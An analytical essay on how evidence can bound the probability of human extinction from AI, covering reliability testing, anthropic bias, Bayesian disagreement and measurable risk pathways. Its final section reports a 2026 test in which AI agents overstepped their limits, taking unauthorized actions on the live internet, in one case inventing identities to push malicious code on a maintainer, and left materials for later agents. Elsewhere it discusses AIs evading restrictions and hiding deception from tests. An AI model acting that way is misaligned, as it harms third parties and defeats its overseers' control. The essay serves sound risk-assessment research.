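Engineers can create a record of survival by running a machine and watching for failures, but demonstrating a very low failure rate this way takes too long. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running side by side.

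Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar result for a target ten times stricter, a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years on average for one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

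Littlewood and Strigini also show that if an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, her probability of another t hours without one should be t₀/(t₀ + t). After a billion hours without a failure, for example, her probability of a billion more should be only 50%.

When this formula is applied to extinction, the result depends heavily on the choice of record. Using the four years since ChatGPT, it gives a 29 per cent chance of surviving the next decade, and so a 71 per cent chance of extinction. Using the 200,000 years of modern humans, it gives a 0.005 per cent chance of extinction in the next decade. The first estimate comes almost entirely from the engineer's starting assumption, which four years of data do little to correct, while the second is based on years in which AI did not exist.

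Testing an AI system and fixing what goes wrong may not be enough to make it safe. This process improves software, but the improvements get slower because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Replacing one AI model with another is a much larger change than a repair, so the old model's hours without failure are even weaker evidence about the new one.

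The company might instead appeal to the success of its development method. If the method has worked n times out of n, and the company had no earlier opinion about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh fails is still 1 in 12. The calculation also assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

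Multiplying the failure rates of backup systems can understate how often they fail together, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three teams write separate versions of a program and each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures would coincide about once in 10 billion hours or less. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more common than independence would imply. Testers could easily miss this problem in a more reliable system. If two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test has more than a 90 per cent chance of finding no coincident failure, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the failures are independent.

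A popular AI system can build up hours of use much faster than an aircraft computer. If 100 million people use a chatbot for an hour a week, it reaches 3 billion hours in 30 weeks. But a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Hours spent helping with homework would show little about how the same model would behave if it ran a laboratory or trained its own successor. Computers have since made long tests much easier to simulate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini judged that the main doubt had therefore shifted from the number of hours to whether the test set-up can be trusted.

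### The anthropic shadow

The limits so far don't account for the fact that nobody would be here to calculate them if humanity had died out. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only some histories leave observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes people underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have killed their ancestors.

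Imagine 2,000 planets like Earth. Over a million years, each has an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and each eruption leaves the planet's inhabitants a 10 per cent chance of survival. About 1,000 planets have no eruption, and about 100 have one that their inhabitants survive. If the inhabitants of these 1,100 planets pooled their geological records without knowing about the other 900, they would put the chance of an eruption at 100 in 1,100, or about 9 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

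In general, let P be the probability of the disaster and Q the probability that humans survive it if it happens. Given that people exist today, the probability that the disaster happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The overconfidence factor is the true probability P divided by this result, which gives (1 − P + PQ)/Q. With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, it is 0.55/0.1 = 5.5. (If Q stands for the probability of extinction instead, the same factor is (1 − PQ)/(1 − Q), and the example needs Q = 0.9. Putting 0.1 into that version by mistake gives 1.06, and the bias all but disappears.)

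The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They point out that geologists could never find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth within the last million years, however common such impacts are, because geologists would not exist after such an impact.

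Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, arguing that long survival is itself evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose Earth's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and that people survive an eruption 10 per cent of the time. Is the chance of an eruption in each period 1 in 2, or is it 1 in 11, the frequency in the record?

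| Evidence | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| The record has exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The 4 to 1 in the middle row reflects the anthropic shadow. Even a high eruption rate would usually leave few eruptions in survivors' records, so finding only one is weak evidence that eruptions are rare. But survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and it outweighs this effect. The total of 72 to 1 is exactly the ratio by which one head in 11 coin tosses favors a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance.

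The agreement with the coin is no accident. The probability of k disasters in N periods, all of which people survive, is

[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × P^k (1 − P)^(N−k) × Q^k.

Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it drops out when one compares those values. Ćirković and colleagues give an equivalent formula when they extend their model to several disasters, but they don't draw this conclusion from it. The formula does support an inference about how deadly disasters are. If each eruption has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, surviving two is 81 times as likely as it would be if each had a 90 per cent chance.

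### Whether survival counts as evidence

Defending the anthropic shadow requires leaving out the top row of the table. A defender might argue that people learn nothing from their survival, because they could never have observed their own extinction. Similarly, a fishing net with six-inch holes never catches small fish, so its owner learns little from a catch of large fish about how many small ones are in the pond.

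Thomas replies that people should reason from the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. If the net's designer had made it to catch every fish in that pond, its large holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, a long history is more likely on a safe planet, even if people could not have observed a short one.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen everyone on Earth die, so she should obviously count their survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A human who knows everything she knows about Earth differs from her only in knowing that he is the human and not the Martian. Thomas can't see why this should change the human's estimate of the eruption rate.

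Some theories of how observers should reason about their own existence complicate this step. Suppose a person has forgotten who he is and gives equal credence to a world with 10 people and a world with 100. Learning that he is one particular person who exists in both worlds favours the smaller world by 10 to 1, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being that person there and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one. Disasters reduce the number of people who ever live, so on this reasoning, learning who one is can change the probability one should assign to a disaster. On other theories, the fact that one exists at all favours worlds with more people, which can cancel the effect.

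Thomas avoids this dispute by starting from an ordinary situation, in which people know who they are and match their credences to known chances. He doesn't think that the way people estimate a coin's bias should depend on how many people would live if it landed heads. He admits that others will contest this. Someone might think of herself as a random draw from the survivors on a vast number of planets. Some planets would have survivors even if eruptions were frequent, so on her view survival is no evidence of how frequent eruptions are, and the anthropic shadow returns. Thomas has the better argument, because she has to set aside the fact that Earth in particular survived, which the Martian would count as evidence.

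The limits on natural extinction hold up fairly well on either view. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test what happens if a species needs time to develop science before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, a species develops science through a single chance event. Even if that event is extremely rare, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000. A species in great danger could develop science only if it did so unusually early, so its scientists would find that their species had a short history.

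The limit fails if science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, because every species with scientists would then have a long history, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a strict timetable implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas argues that even a strict timetable requires no correction, because the time science takes to develop doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so the original limits still hold once survival counts as evidence.

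The dispute matters very little for AI. With a four-year record and a constant risk, a believer in the anthropic shadow concludes that survival provides no evidence about the annual probability of extinction. Thomas's approach gives an upper limit of 53 per cent for that probability.

### Records that escape the bias

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias only for hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, and only where researchers rely mainly on traces on Earth. Telescope counts of asteroids don't have this bias, because the asteroids now in orbit would be there whether or not an earlier one had hit Earth. The Moon's craters are also free of it in principle, but geologists can't date most of them precisely. The extinction rates of other mammals are largely free of it too, since human scientists could exist whether or not some distant species had died out.

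Observation selection doesn't hide small disasters either. A volcano that destroys one town leaves plenty of people to record it, so the frequency of such eruptions is as easy to estimate as that of any other event. The same is true of AI failures that leave survivors, though their records can be incomplete for ordinary reasons, such as companies keeping incidents secret.

### Near misses

If a disaster has never happened, researchers can still count near misses, meaning any events that could have led to it. The annual rate of disasters equals the annual rate of these events multiplied by the fraction that end in disaster. The rate of these events can be measured if people agree on what counts and report it. But the record still contains no disasters from which to estimate the fraction.

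Suppose researchers find 20 near misses in 80 years and no disaster. That is one near miss every four years, and the zero-event formula gives an upper limit of 14 per cent on the chance that one turns into a disaster. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 3.5 per cent a year, hardly better than the 3.7 per cent from the 80 years alone. Counting 2,000 minor incidents instead doesn't help, because the limit per incident falls to 0.15 per cent but there are 25 incidents a year, which again gives about 3.7 per cent a year. With k near misses in n years, the annual limit is roughly (k/n) × (3/k) = 3/n, so the number of near misses cancels out.

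Investigators can still learn from near misses which safeguards failed and which one held, and they may discover a route to disaster that nobody had considered. If the chance that a near miss turns into a disaster stays the same, twice as many near misses mean twice the risk, even if nobody knows the original risk. Better safeguards or more dangerous technology would change that chance.

Any estimate of the extinction risk from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 depends heavily on an unmeasured step, the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance that such a war would cause extinction and multiply it by his odds. This gives a risk of between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual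 risk of natural extinction.

Kennedy's odds expressed his own degree of belief, and the 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. If the chance that a nuclear war causes extinction were 10 per cent, the risk of extinction in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 30. If it were 0.001 per cent, the risk would have been between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 200,000, which is below the 1 in 87,000 limit for natural causes. No war has involved more than two nuclear weapons, so we have no record that would help us choose between these values.

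Researchers can count the AI incidents of 2026 and study how each one began and ended. But none of them caused extinction, so the measured share of incidents that lead to extinction is zero. That share could be quite different for incidents involving more capable systems.

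## Rival models that fit the same evidence

Two people can agree on every fact about AI so far and still disagree widely about extinction, because they use different models of where AI development leads. Bayes' rule shows how far shared evidence should bring them together. A person's *prior odds* are the odds she gives one model against another before she sees the evidence, and her *posterior odds* are the odds she gives afterwards:

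posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If two rival models make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of that evidence will change the odds between them.

### How far a weak record can move an estimate

Suppose a high-risk model puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 90 per cent, and a low-risk model puts it at 1 per cent. Someone who gives the high-risk model a probability of w has a total extinction probability of

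0.9w + 0.01(1 − w).

Suppose also that everything people have observed about AI favours one of the models by at most a factor of two, and that people disagree about which model it favours. The table shows the conclusions that three people with different priors could reach.

| Prior probability of the high-risk model | Total extinction probability before the evidence | Possible totals after the evidence |
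|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 3.3% to 9.5% |
| 50% | 46% | 31% to 60% |
| 95% | 86% | 82% to 88% |

The three ranges don't overlap, so anyone who knows a person's prior can already tell roughly where she will end up.

Evidence that doubles the odds of one hypothesis over another provides one *bit*. Moving from odds of 1:99 to 99:1 takes a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, or about 13 bits. The four years of survival since ChatGPT came out provide only about 0.06 bits in favour of zero risk over a constant risk of 10 per cent per decade. At that rate, moving from 1:99 to 99:1 would take about 870 years of survival.

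According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), a Bayesian's prior still shapes her credences inside the identification region however much data she has, as with the hidden coin. But Florens and Simoni (2021) add in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that a prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone leave open. For example, someone who believes that extinction risk rises with the number of AI systems that escape their operators' control will learn about that risk by counting escapes. She assumed that link, though, and can't check it by counting escapes.

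### Evidence that does not discriminate

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, turns this problem into a general argument against point estimates of AI risk. The essay calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give it about the same value on the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, but the essay argues that p(doom) is not.

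The essay's two example frameworks come from a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone, replied with a parable in which AGI is an incoming asteroid and Bostrom's argument is the reasoning of a cult. The author uses Bostrom to represent a low-risk framework and Yudkowsky to represent a high-risk one. Bostrom is an awkward choice, as the author concedes in a footnote, because his paper works out what to do for every risk of catastrophe from 1 to 99 per cent without estimating the actual risk.

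The author's first premise, *evidential screening*, is that the history of AI so far fits a model that ends in catastrophe about as well as one that ends safely. The likelihood ratio between the two models would then be close to 1, so the answer would depend on the priors.

The author gives ideal reasoners unlimited computing power and a method called Solomonoff induction to show that even they face this problem. The method considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. But program length depends on the programming language, and the author thinks of a framework as a language in which some futures are easier to describe than others. "Doom through deceptive AI" might take a few lines in Yudkowsky's language and many pages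 in Bostrom's.

Suppose that, after all the evidence, one framework favours the high-risk models by at least Δ bits and the other favours the low-risk models by at least Δ bits. Let p_H and p_L be the extinction probabilities that the two groups of models give. Leaving aside any models outside these groups, the frameworks' totals must differ by at least

(p_H − p_L) × (2^Δ − 1) / (2^Δ + 1).

If the two models give probabilities of 90 and 1 per cent, the difference is at least 30 percentage points for an advantage of one bit, 84 points for five bits and 89 points for ten bits. The last figure is nearly the whole gap between the models.

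The author proves a version of this result, but the proof assumes two conditions. One is that switching frameworks reverses which futures count as simple. Nobody has written either framework as a programming language, so nobody knows Δ. The *invariance theorem*, a standard result about program length, shows that K can differ between two languages by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. This is an upper bound on the difference, but the author's conclusion needs a lower bound. Two languages could require a long translation program and still give the high-risk models similar weight.

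The other assumption is evidential screening. The author writes that this property "proves" that data can't settle the matter, but the essay's appendix introduces it as a definition, and a definition can't show that real evidence satisfies it. The author also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched. But if the high-risk model predicts a constant 10 per cent risk per decade, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000, and such a record would be about 15 bits of evidence against that model. Screening could last that long only if the model's predicted danger kept moving later. A model that puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 90 per cent doesn't allow this, and if people are still alive in 2101, the odds shift towards the low-risk model by a factor of 9.9.

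Screening is more plausible for the years before superintelligence exists, since both models could predict an uneventful 2026.

### Evidence that moves people in opposite directions

The essay's second premise, *differential screening*, is that the same observation can move the two camps' estimates further apart. Suppose a new AI model finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways of attacking software through flaws its makers don't know about. Someone in the high-risk camp concludes that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while someone in the low-risk camp expects the scare to prompt governments to act in time. If both start with a 20 per cent probability of extinction, and the news doubles the odds for the first and halves them for the second, their estimates become 33 and 11 per cent.

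Rational people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) show that evidence drives two Bayesians apart about a claim exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who started lower and above 1 for the person who started higher. In one of their examples, two polling experts give a party a 42 and a 58 per cent chance of winning an election, then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks the party picked its weaker candidate and drops to 33 per cent, while the second thinks it picked its stronger one and rises to 67 per cent. Jern's simulations in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* suggest that such cases are fairly common in some kinds of Bayesian model.

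The polling experts disagree because of a side question, how strong each candidate is. For the people who read the zero-day news differently, the side question is whether governments respond to warnings. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that Bayesians can move apart on every question at once, so polarization doesn't always need a side question, as earlier theoretical work suggested it did. But where a side question is responsible, people can investigate it. If governments have tightened the rules after most previous scares, that should matter to both camps in the zero-day case.

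The paper models the gap between the camps, measured in bits, as a random walk in which some observations widen the gap and others narrow it. If each observation moves the gap by one bit and 40 per cent of them widen it, a 13-bit gap takes an average of 65 observations to close. At 49 per cent the average is 650, and above 50 per cent the gap may never close. The paper concludes that agreement would come far too late to matter for policy, but it does not estimate the share of observations that widen the gap.

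The random walk also tracks the wrong quantity. Two people who start at odds of 1:99 and 99:1 and then see 20 bits of evidence for the same model end up at about 10,600:1 and 100 million:1. The gap between their log odds is still 13 bits, yet both are now more than 99.99 per cent sure of the same model. This gap always stays constant for ideal reasoners comparing two fully specified models, because the language a model is written in doesn't change the probability it assigns to the evidence. That follows from a step in the paper's proof. People can still come to agree if the evidence discriminates between the models.

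### What convergence theorems require

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians with different priors will come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), they must first agree about which events have zero probability. If they do, they will eventually give similar probabilities to every future event, and each is certain of this beforehand. For example, two people who watch the same coin will come to agree about its future tosses unless one of them has ruled out something the other considers possible.

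*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary. Nielsen and Stewart relax it slightly. They find that a Bayesian must then be certain that she and the other person will either reach consensus or polarize, but she can't be certain of consensus. The LessWrong author cites their work for the case where each camp gives zero probability to the other's central mechanism. For instance, someone who is certain that AI could never deceive its makers can't learn otherwise by Bayes' rule.

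That case doesn't fit the author's ideal reasoners, who give every computable hypothesis some weight. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to show that such a predictor converges on the truth if the true hypothesis is in its class. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds "even for terrible choices" of programming language, although a bad choice can delay success so much that no general guarantee holds for any finite time.

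People can't rely on this result in practice either. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computer can carry out the full method and that no computable approximation behaves the same way in the long run.

More importantly, none of these theorems guarantees that agreement will come in time to be useful. Unlike the bias of the hidden coin, extinction by 2100 will eventually be confirmed or ruled out, so people who disagree about it now will agree by 2101 if they are still alive. But a government that has to decide in 2026 needs evidence that distinguishes between the models much earlier.

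### Permanent loss

The essay's third premise concerns how the event is defined. Many people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which includes extinction and some outcomes with survivors. The essay points out that no finite record can confirm such a loss, because people might recover after the record ends. A computer program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" has to give its answer after a finite time, so it will misclassify some of them.

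The argument is sound for events that depend only on the infinite future. The author assumes that the catastrophe is such an event, but extinction by a stated date is not, because a simulation that runs to the end of 2100 shows whether anyone is alive then. The third premise is therefore no objection to the extinction probabilities discussed here, although it does apply to many figures that people give for p(doom).

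Even for permanent loss, the theorem guarantees only a minimum error, which halves with each extra bit in the program that does the sorting. For a program of 1,000 bits, about the length of a 125-character sentence, the guaranteed error is at most about 1 in 10^301. The real error might be much larger, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. The author also conjectures that the best programs of a given length in two different languages would classify some futures differently, but says that several attempts to prove this failed.

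The forum user Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, describes a project whose team wanted to ask forecasters about existential catastrophe but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether humanity's long-term potential had been destroyed. Philosophers haven't settled on one definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses several, including one based on how far an event lowers the expected value of the future. On that definition, two people with different forecasts could disagree about whether a catastrophe had already happened.

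### Aliens and a moon-sized meteor

One commenter on the essay imagined an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a moon-sized meteor heading straight for them. They have never observed such a collision, but they know physics and geology, so it would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable. The commenter thought AI was similar, because the everyday world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and people who argue about AI doom constantly appeal to it. An ideal reasoner could use this evidence to overwhelm any prior, and could even simulate a million civilizations, atom by atom, as they build superintelligence.

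The author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens know the mechanism and can measure its parts, but replied that people disagree about the mechanism with AI. More data will help only if it distinguishes between the rival mechanisms, and unlimited computing power can't create such data. Even a reasoner who knew the future position of every atom would have to decide whether that arrangement counted as doom.

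The last point fails for extinction, since anyone who could see every atom could check whether any humans were left. The rest of the reply assumes what the commenter disputes. Present evidence can't distinguish between two models that predict all of it equally well, but the author doesn't show that any actual pair of models does this. A theory in which institutions keep AI safe must include claims about how companies behave under competition and how regulators respond to accidents, and there is plenty of evidence about both.

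The commenter's ideal reasoner doesn't help in practice, though, because nobody can simulate one civilization atom by atom, let alone a million. The present world may contain enough information for a being with unlimited computing power to settle the question and still leave human researchers with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The author has made a plausible case that they are in this position now, but hasn't shown that they must remain there.

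### Invisible to science?

Two years before the LessWrong essay, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked what kind of model could test an argument for extinction. They chose the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, and took no position on whether it is true. The argument for it has four steps:

1. People will specify goals imperfectly.
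2. An AI with an imperfect goal will have reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources.
3. Taken far enough, this would kill everyone.
4. A powerful enough AI would get round any restrictions.

Each step in the argument adds a requirement for a useful model. Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be built-in labels, because an AI with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" has no difficulty with imperfect goals. Almost everything in the model must be open to change or destruction. Some outcomes must represent human extinction, which rules out most computer games. The AI must also have some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people to act for it, copying itself or using a loophole its designers missed. A perfect simulation of the real world would meet all these conditions, but nobody could solve it mathematically. Solvable toy models leave out something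 the argument depends on.

An experiment that directly tested whether AI would cause human extinction could kill everyone, and even indirect tests may require researchers to build more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether the risk is real.

The paper raises this as a possibility but doesn't prove it. Its conditions make a good model more complicated, but don't show that one is impossible. It also examines a single argument, about AI agents with unlimited ability to pursue a goal, which real systems may never have. The paper suggests splitting the question into smaller problems that simpler models could handle. The argument's second step, for example, doesn't require a model of human extinction. Researchers can also test parts of the argument on the more capable AI systems that companies are already building for commercial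 reasons.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) deals with a related difficulty, that analysts can't assign probabilities to catastrophes they haven't thought of. It proposes that some people write detailed catastrophe scenarios while others estimate their likelihood and cost, as insurance underwriters do. The scenarios could reveal a model that everyone had missed, but the likelihood estimates would still depend largely on the estimators' priors.

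### How much a credence should be expected to move

A person's own expectations about future evidence also limit what she can consistently believe now. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that many people become more worried about AI each time a better model comes out, even when they had expected the improvement. For a consistent Bayesian, today's credence equals the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If her credence is now p, and she thinks it will reach q or more with probability r, that average is at least r × q. It can't exceed p, so

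r ≤ p/q.

Someone who puts the probability of doom at 1 per cent should therefore think there is at most a 10 per cent chance that her estimate will ever reach 10 per cent. Carlsmith applies the rule to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the probability of AI doom at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 per cent. If seeing an impressive new model would raise her estimate that far, she must consider such a model extremely unlikely. Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense at present, and Carlsmith suspects that this is the larger disagreement. The rule applies equally to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of doom should see at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling to 99 per cent.

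People can still predict the direction in which their estimate of a risk will probably change. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a waterfall. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 per cent. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe may also expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But if her estimate of the risk jumps to 50 per cent, either she has learned something surprising or her earlier figure was wrong.

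Carlsmith thinks his 2021 estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was wrong. He had put it at 5 per cent, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would arrive at 65 per cent, which implied that he would see only about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe once they existed. He realized that he would be much more worried than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate. He warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency, because many such figures never came with worked-out expectations about future evidence.

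Mathematicians call the rule about averages the *martingale property*. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that real beliefs often violate it, since people join like-minded groups and their views then shift predictably. Someone who expects to become more worried about AI simply because she is about to join a group of worried people also violates it.

The rule can show whether a person accepts evidential screening, but not whether 1 per cent or 90 per cent is correct, because she can hold either consistently. If she thinks that no evidence from before the catastrophe could distinguish the models, she should expect her odds between them to stay the same. If she can describe a result that would change those odds, she believes that such evidence can distinguish them, and she should also say what she will conclude if the result doesn't appear.

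### Predictions that could separate the models

The LessWrong post's remedy is for rival camps to agree on an observable precursor of catastrophe, and on what it would mean, before anyone looks for it. One suggested precursor is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human direction. Suppose the high-risk model gives this a 60 per cent chance within three years, and the low-risk model gives it 10 per cent. If it happens, the odds shift towards the high-risk model by a factor of six, or about 2.6 bits. If it doesn't, they shift towards the low-risk model by a factor of 2.25.

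Someone who starts with a 5 per cent credence in the high-risk model has a total extinction probability of 5.5 per cent. If the extinction probability within each model stays fixed, the event would raise her total to about 22 per cent and its absence would lower it to 3 per cent. She gives the event a 12.5 per cent chance, so her two possible totals, weighted by probability, still average 5.5 per cent, as the martingale property requires. Six independent results that each favoured the same model by a factor of six would supply more than the 13 bits needed to go from 1:99 to 99:1, but six reports of the same underlying failure would supply far less.

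Each camp could make such predictions about several disputed steps in the arguments for and against catastrophe. The entries below are examples, which the camps would have to replace with their own probabilities and dates.

| Question | High-risk prediction | Low-risk prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Do restrictions hold as AI systems become more capable? | Systems get round them more often | Breaches become rarer |
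| Does training remove deceptive behavior? | It returns in more capable systems | It becomes rare and stays rare |
| Do governments act on serious warnings? | Few lasting changes follow | Binding limits follow and companies obey them |

A test for deception may not distinguish a high-risk model from a low-risk one. The high-risk model may predict that a capable AI system will hide its deception until it is strong enough to act, in which case both models predict clean test results. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers may give little warning, but he objects to people who count bad results as evidence of danger and refuse to count good results as evidence of safety. If a failed test would raise a person's credence in doom, a passed test has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Researchers could make a pass more informative by also inspecting the system's internal workings, provided that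 the system can't fake those too.

Observing a precursor does not help choose between models that give it the same probability, even if both camps accept it as a precursor. Two models could give the same probability to an AI system seizing $100 million of computing power, but the chance that such a system goes on to kill everyone could be 90 per cent under one and 1 per cent under the other. Observing the seizure would leave the odds between the models unchanged. It could still raise the overall probability of extinction, because extinction would be more likely under both models, but the size of the increase would depend on the step from seizure to extinction, which nobody has observed.

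## Conditional transitions that can be measured

Researchers can run some of the early steps on the path from present AI systems to extinction hundreds of times, though they cannot run the whole path. Each step is a conditional transition, and its probability is the chance of reaching the next stated condition given that the current one holds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of AI catastrophe as sequences of steps, from a hazard (such as a model with dangerous knowledge) through an event to the resulting harm, but does not try to quantify these paths.

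To estimate the probability of a step, researchers need a defined starting condition, repeated trials, an observable outcome and a count of all the trials, including those in which nothing happened. A news story about an AI agent that attacked a company reports an outcome, but not how many agents had the same opportunity and didn't attack, so researchers can't calculate a rate from it. A step like "humans lose control of AI" has no agreed starting condition or outcome, so researchers wouldn't know which trials to run. Three reports from 2026 meet these requirements to different degrees.

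### Unsanctioned actions in a cyber test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent (a model working on its own over many steps) took unauthorized actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

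Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent if the runs were independent. But the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
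| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall figure of 8 per cent depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would have been about 21 per cent.

That 21 per cent is the chance that a run contains at least one unsanctioned action on the live internet when the agent is Mythos 5, has open internet access, and faces AISI's challenge under AISI's instructions with the developer's filters against cyber misuse turned off. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but set no explicit rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

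The runs were not independent, either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. Suppose the runs came in batches of ten and outcomes within a batch had a correlation of 0.2. The 122 runs would then carry about as much information as 44 independent ones (122 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the interval would widen to about 3 to 20 per cent. Widening the interval doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that finds a predecessor's materials starts from a different condition. AISI also catalogued 19 actions, but most of them belonged to one agent's sustained effort, so counting actions instead of runs would make the dependence worse.

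### AI help for laboratory novices

Many people worry that AI could help someone without training make a biological weapon. One step in making such a weapon is completing difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this step. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models.

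Four of the 77 people who had AI help completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI help cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

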